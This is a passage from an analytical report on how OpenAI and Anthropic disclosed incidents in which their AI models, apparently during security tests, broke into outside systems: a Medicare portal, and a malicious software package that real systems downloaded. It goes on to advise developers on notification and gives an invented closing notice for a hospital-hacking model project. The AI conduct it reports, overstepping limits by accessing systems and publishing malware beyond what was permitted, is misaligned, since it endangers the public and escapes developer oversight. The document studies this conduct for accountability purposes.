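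OpenAI discovered the break-in while searching old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had recorded it by August 12, but the company didn't tell the government until September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later and said there was no sign so far that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

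| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 24 | 14 | OpenAI, and then a growing number of officials |

OpenAI could most easily have avoided the middle 29 days of the delay. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The wait also left other people at risk. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, confirmed the flaw on September 15, so another attacker could probably have used it all summer.

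OpenAI's eventual email was reasonably informative. The company explained how the model had got in and what it had read, reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or passwords, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But it sent the email to an address for public reports of security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials didn't hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. The government was responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI could probably have avoided most of it by phoning the national cybersecurity agency.

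OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

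#### How Anthropic handled its incidents

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents much faster once it started looking for them. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing its security tests on July 23 and announced three break-ins a week later. In one, a Claude model had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

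That first account left out the fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic explains in its September assessment that it had relied on a quick AI-assisted search because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. On August 31, before it had finished its analysis, the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes the changes it was making. It published the full assessment on September 9, the same day, California time, that OpenAI emailed Services Australia. By then Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

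The two cases aren't exactly comparable, because July 30 is when Anthropic told the public, and the affected organisations may have heard on a different date. Anthropic was also no better at noticing break-ins, since the fourth incident had gone undetected for about seven months. But announcing what it knew and correcting the account later was clearly better than waiting for a complete one, because missing the fourth incident meant Anthropic had to issue a correction, while OpenAI's wait left a government website exposed.

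#### What to send, and to whom

A developer should send two messages, the first within a day of finding good evidence that someone outside the company may be at risk, or sooner if the law requires it. This message needs to include only which system the model reached, when, what the recipient should do now, and whom to call at any hour. The second can give the full account once the investigation is further along.

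The first message should go to a named security contact and, if a public service is involved, to the national cybersecurity agency. Someone should then phone to check that the right people have read it. The developer should send details of the attack separately through a secure channel, because an intruder may be reading ordinary email.

The developer and the recipient also need to agree on when to tell the public. The Australian documents show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A short delay can give the recipient time to fix the flaw, but it should have a deadline so that neither side can use it to avoid embarrassment.

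OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it went back through old runs. After a project ends, there may be nobody left with the time or knowledge to do that. Before breaking up the team, the developer should therefore search the project's logs for contact with outside systems.

### A model closing notice

A closing notice is a public statement of what happened to a stopped project and who is still responsible for it. The company should publish a short version soon after stopping the project and update it with later decisions. The example below is a late version for Kestrel, with invented details. A real notice would also include names and telephone numbers.

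> **Project Kestrel: closing notice**
>
> *June 4, 2029. This replaces our notice of January 20, 2027. Both versions will stay online.*
>
> **What we attempted.** We trained an AI model to test the security of hospital networks.
>
> **Why we stopped.** In internal tests, the model planned working attacks on hospitals. On January 12, 2027, a mistake in our network settings let it reach the internet, and it read files at a clinic. We phoned the clinic that evening and ended the project permanently the next day. We never released the model or used it for other work.
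>
> **Personal data.** We trained the model partly on 40 million posts from patient forums, which we had no legal basis for copying. We have deleted them with the agreement of the authorities in Ireland and the United States.
>
> **What we destroyed.** We erased all 137 copies of the model we found, including altered versions and a smaller model trained to imitate it. The last backups expired on May 30, 2029. We also destroyed the program that rewarded the model for successful attacks. We gave each hospital our map of its network and then destroyed our own copies. An outside auditor checked our records of this work. We can't rule out a copy that nobody found.
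>
> **What we kept.** We still have the incident logs without patients' details, our safety report, our tests of hacking ability and our notes on methods that failed. We also have one offline copy of the model's attack programs, which we will destroy when most of the affected hospitals have installed the fixes.
>
> **What we are withholding, and why.** We have published the safety report with three kinds of omission:
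>
> - 31 pages on the training method, because they would help someone build a similar model and do little for defenders
> - details of 6 of the 44 software flaws the model found, because their makers haven't finished the fixes
> - the names of the clinic and of junior staff, for privacy
>
> We have withheld nothing for commercial reasons. Three outside reviewers read the full report. They agreed with these omissions but thought our first draft said too little about the network mistake, so we added two pages on it.
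>
> **Who can see more.** People who defend hospital networks can apply to the independent custodian to see the attack programs. The custodian will also consider requests to see the tests. Nobody can apply to see the training method.
>
> **Whom to contact.** Hospitals and software makers can call our security desk at any hour. Anyone who thinks they have found a copy of the model should call the same number and should not run it. Complaints about what we are withholding go to the chair of the outside reviewers, who doesn't work for us. If our company closes, the custodian will take over these duties. We have already paid for ten years of its work.
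>
> **When we will review this.** The reviewers will look at every omission again on June 1, 2030. We will publish each omitted item unless they agree in writing that we should keep withholding it. They will meet earlier if the last flaw is fixed, if someone else publishes the training method, or if a suspected copy of the model appears.
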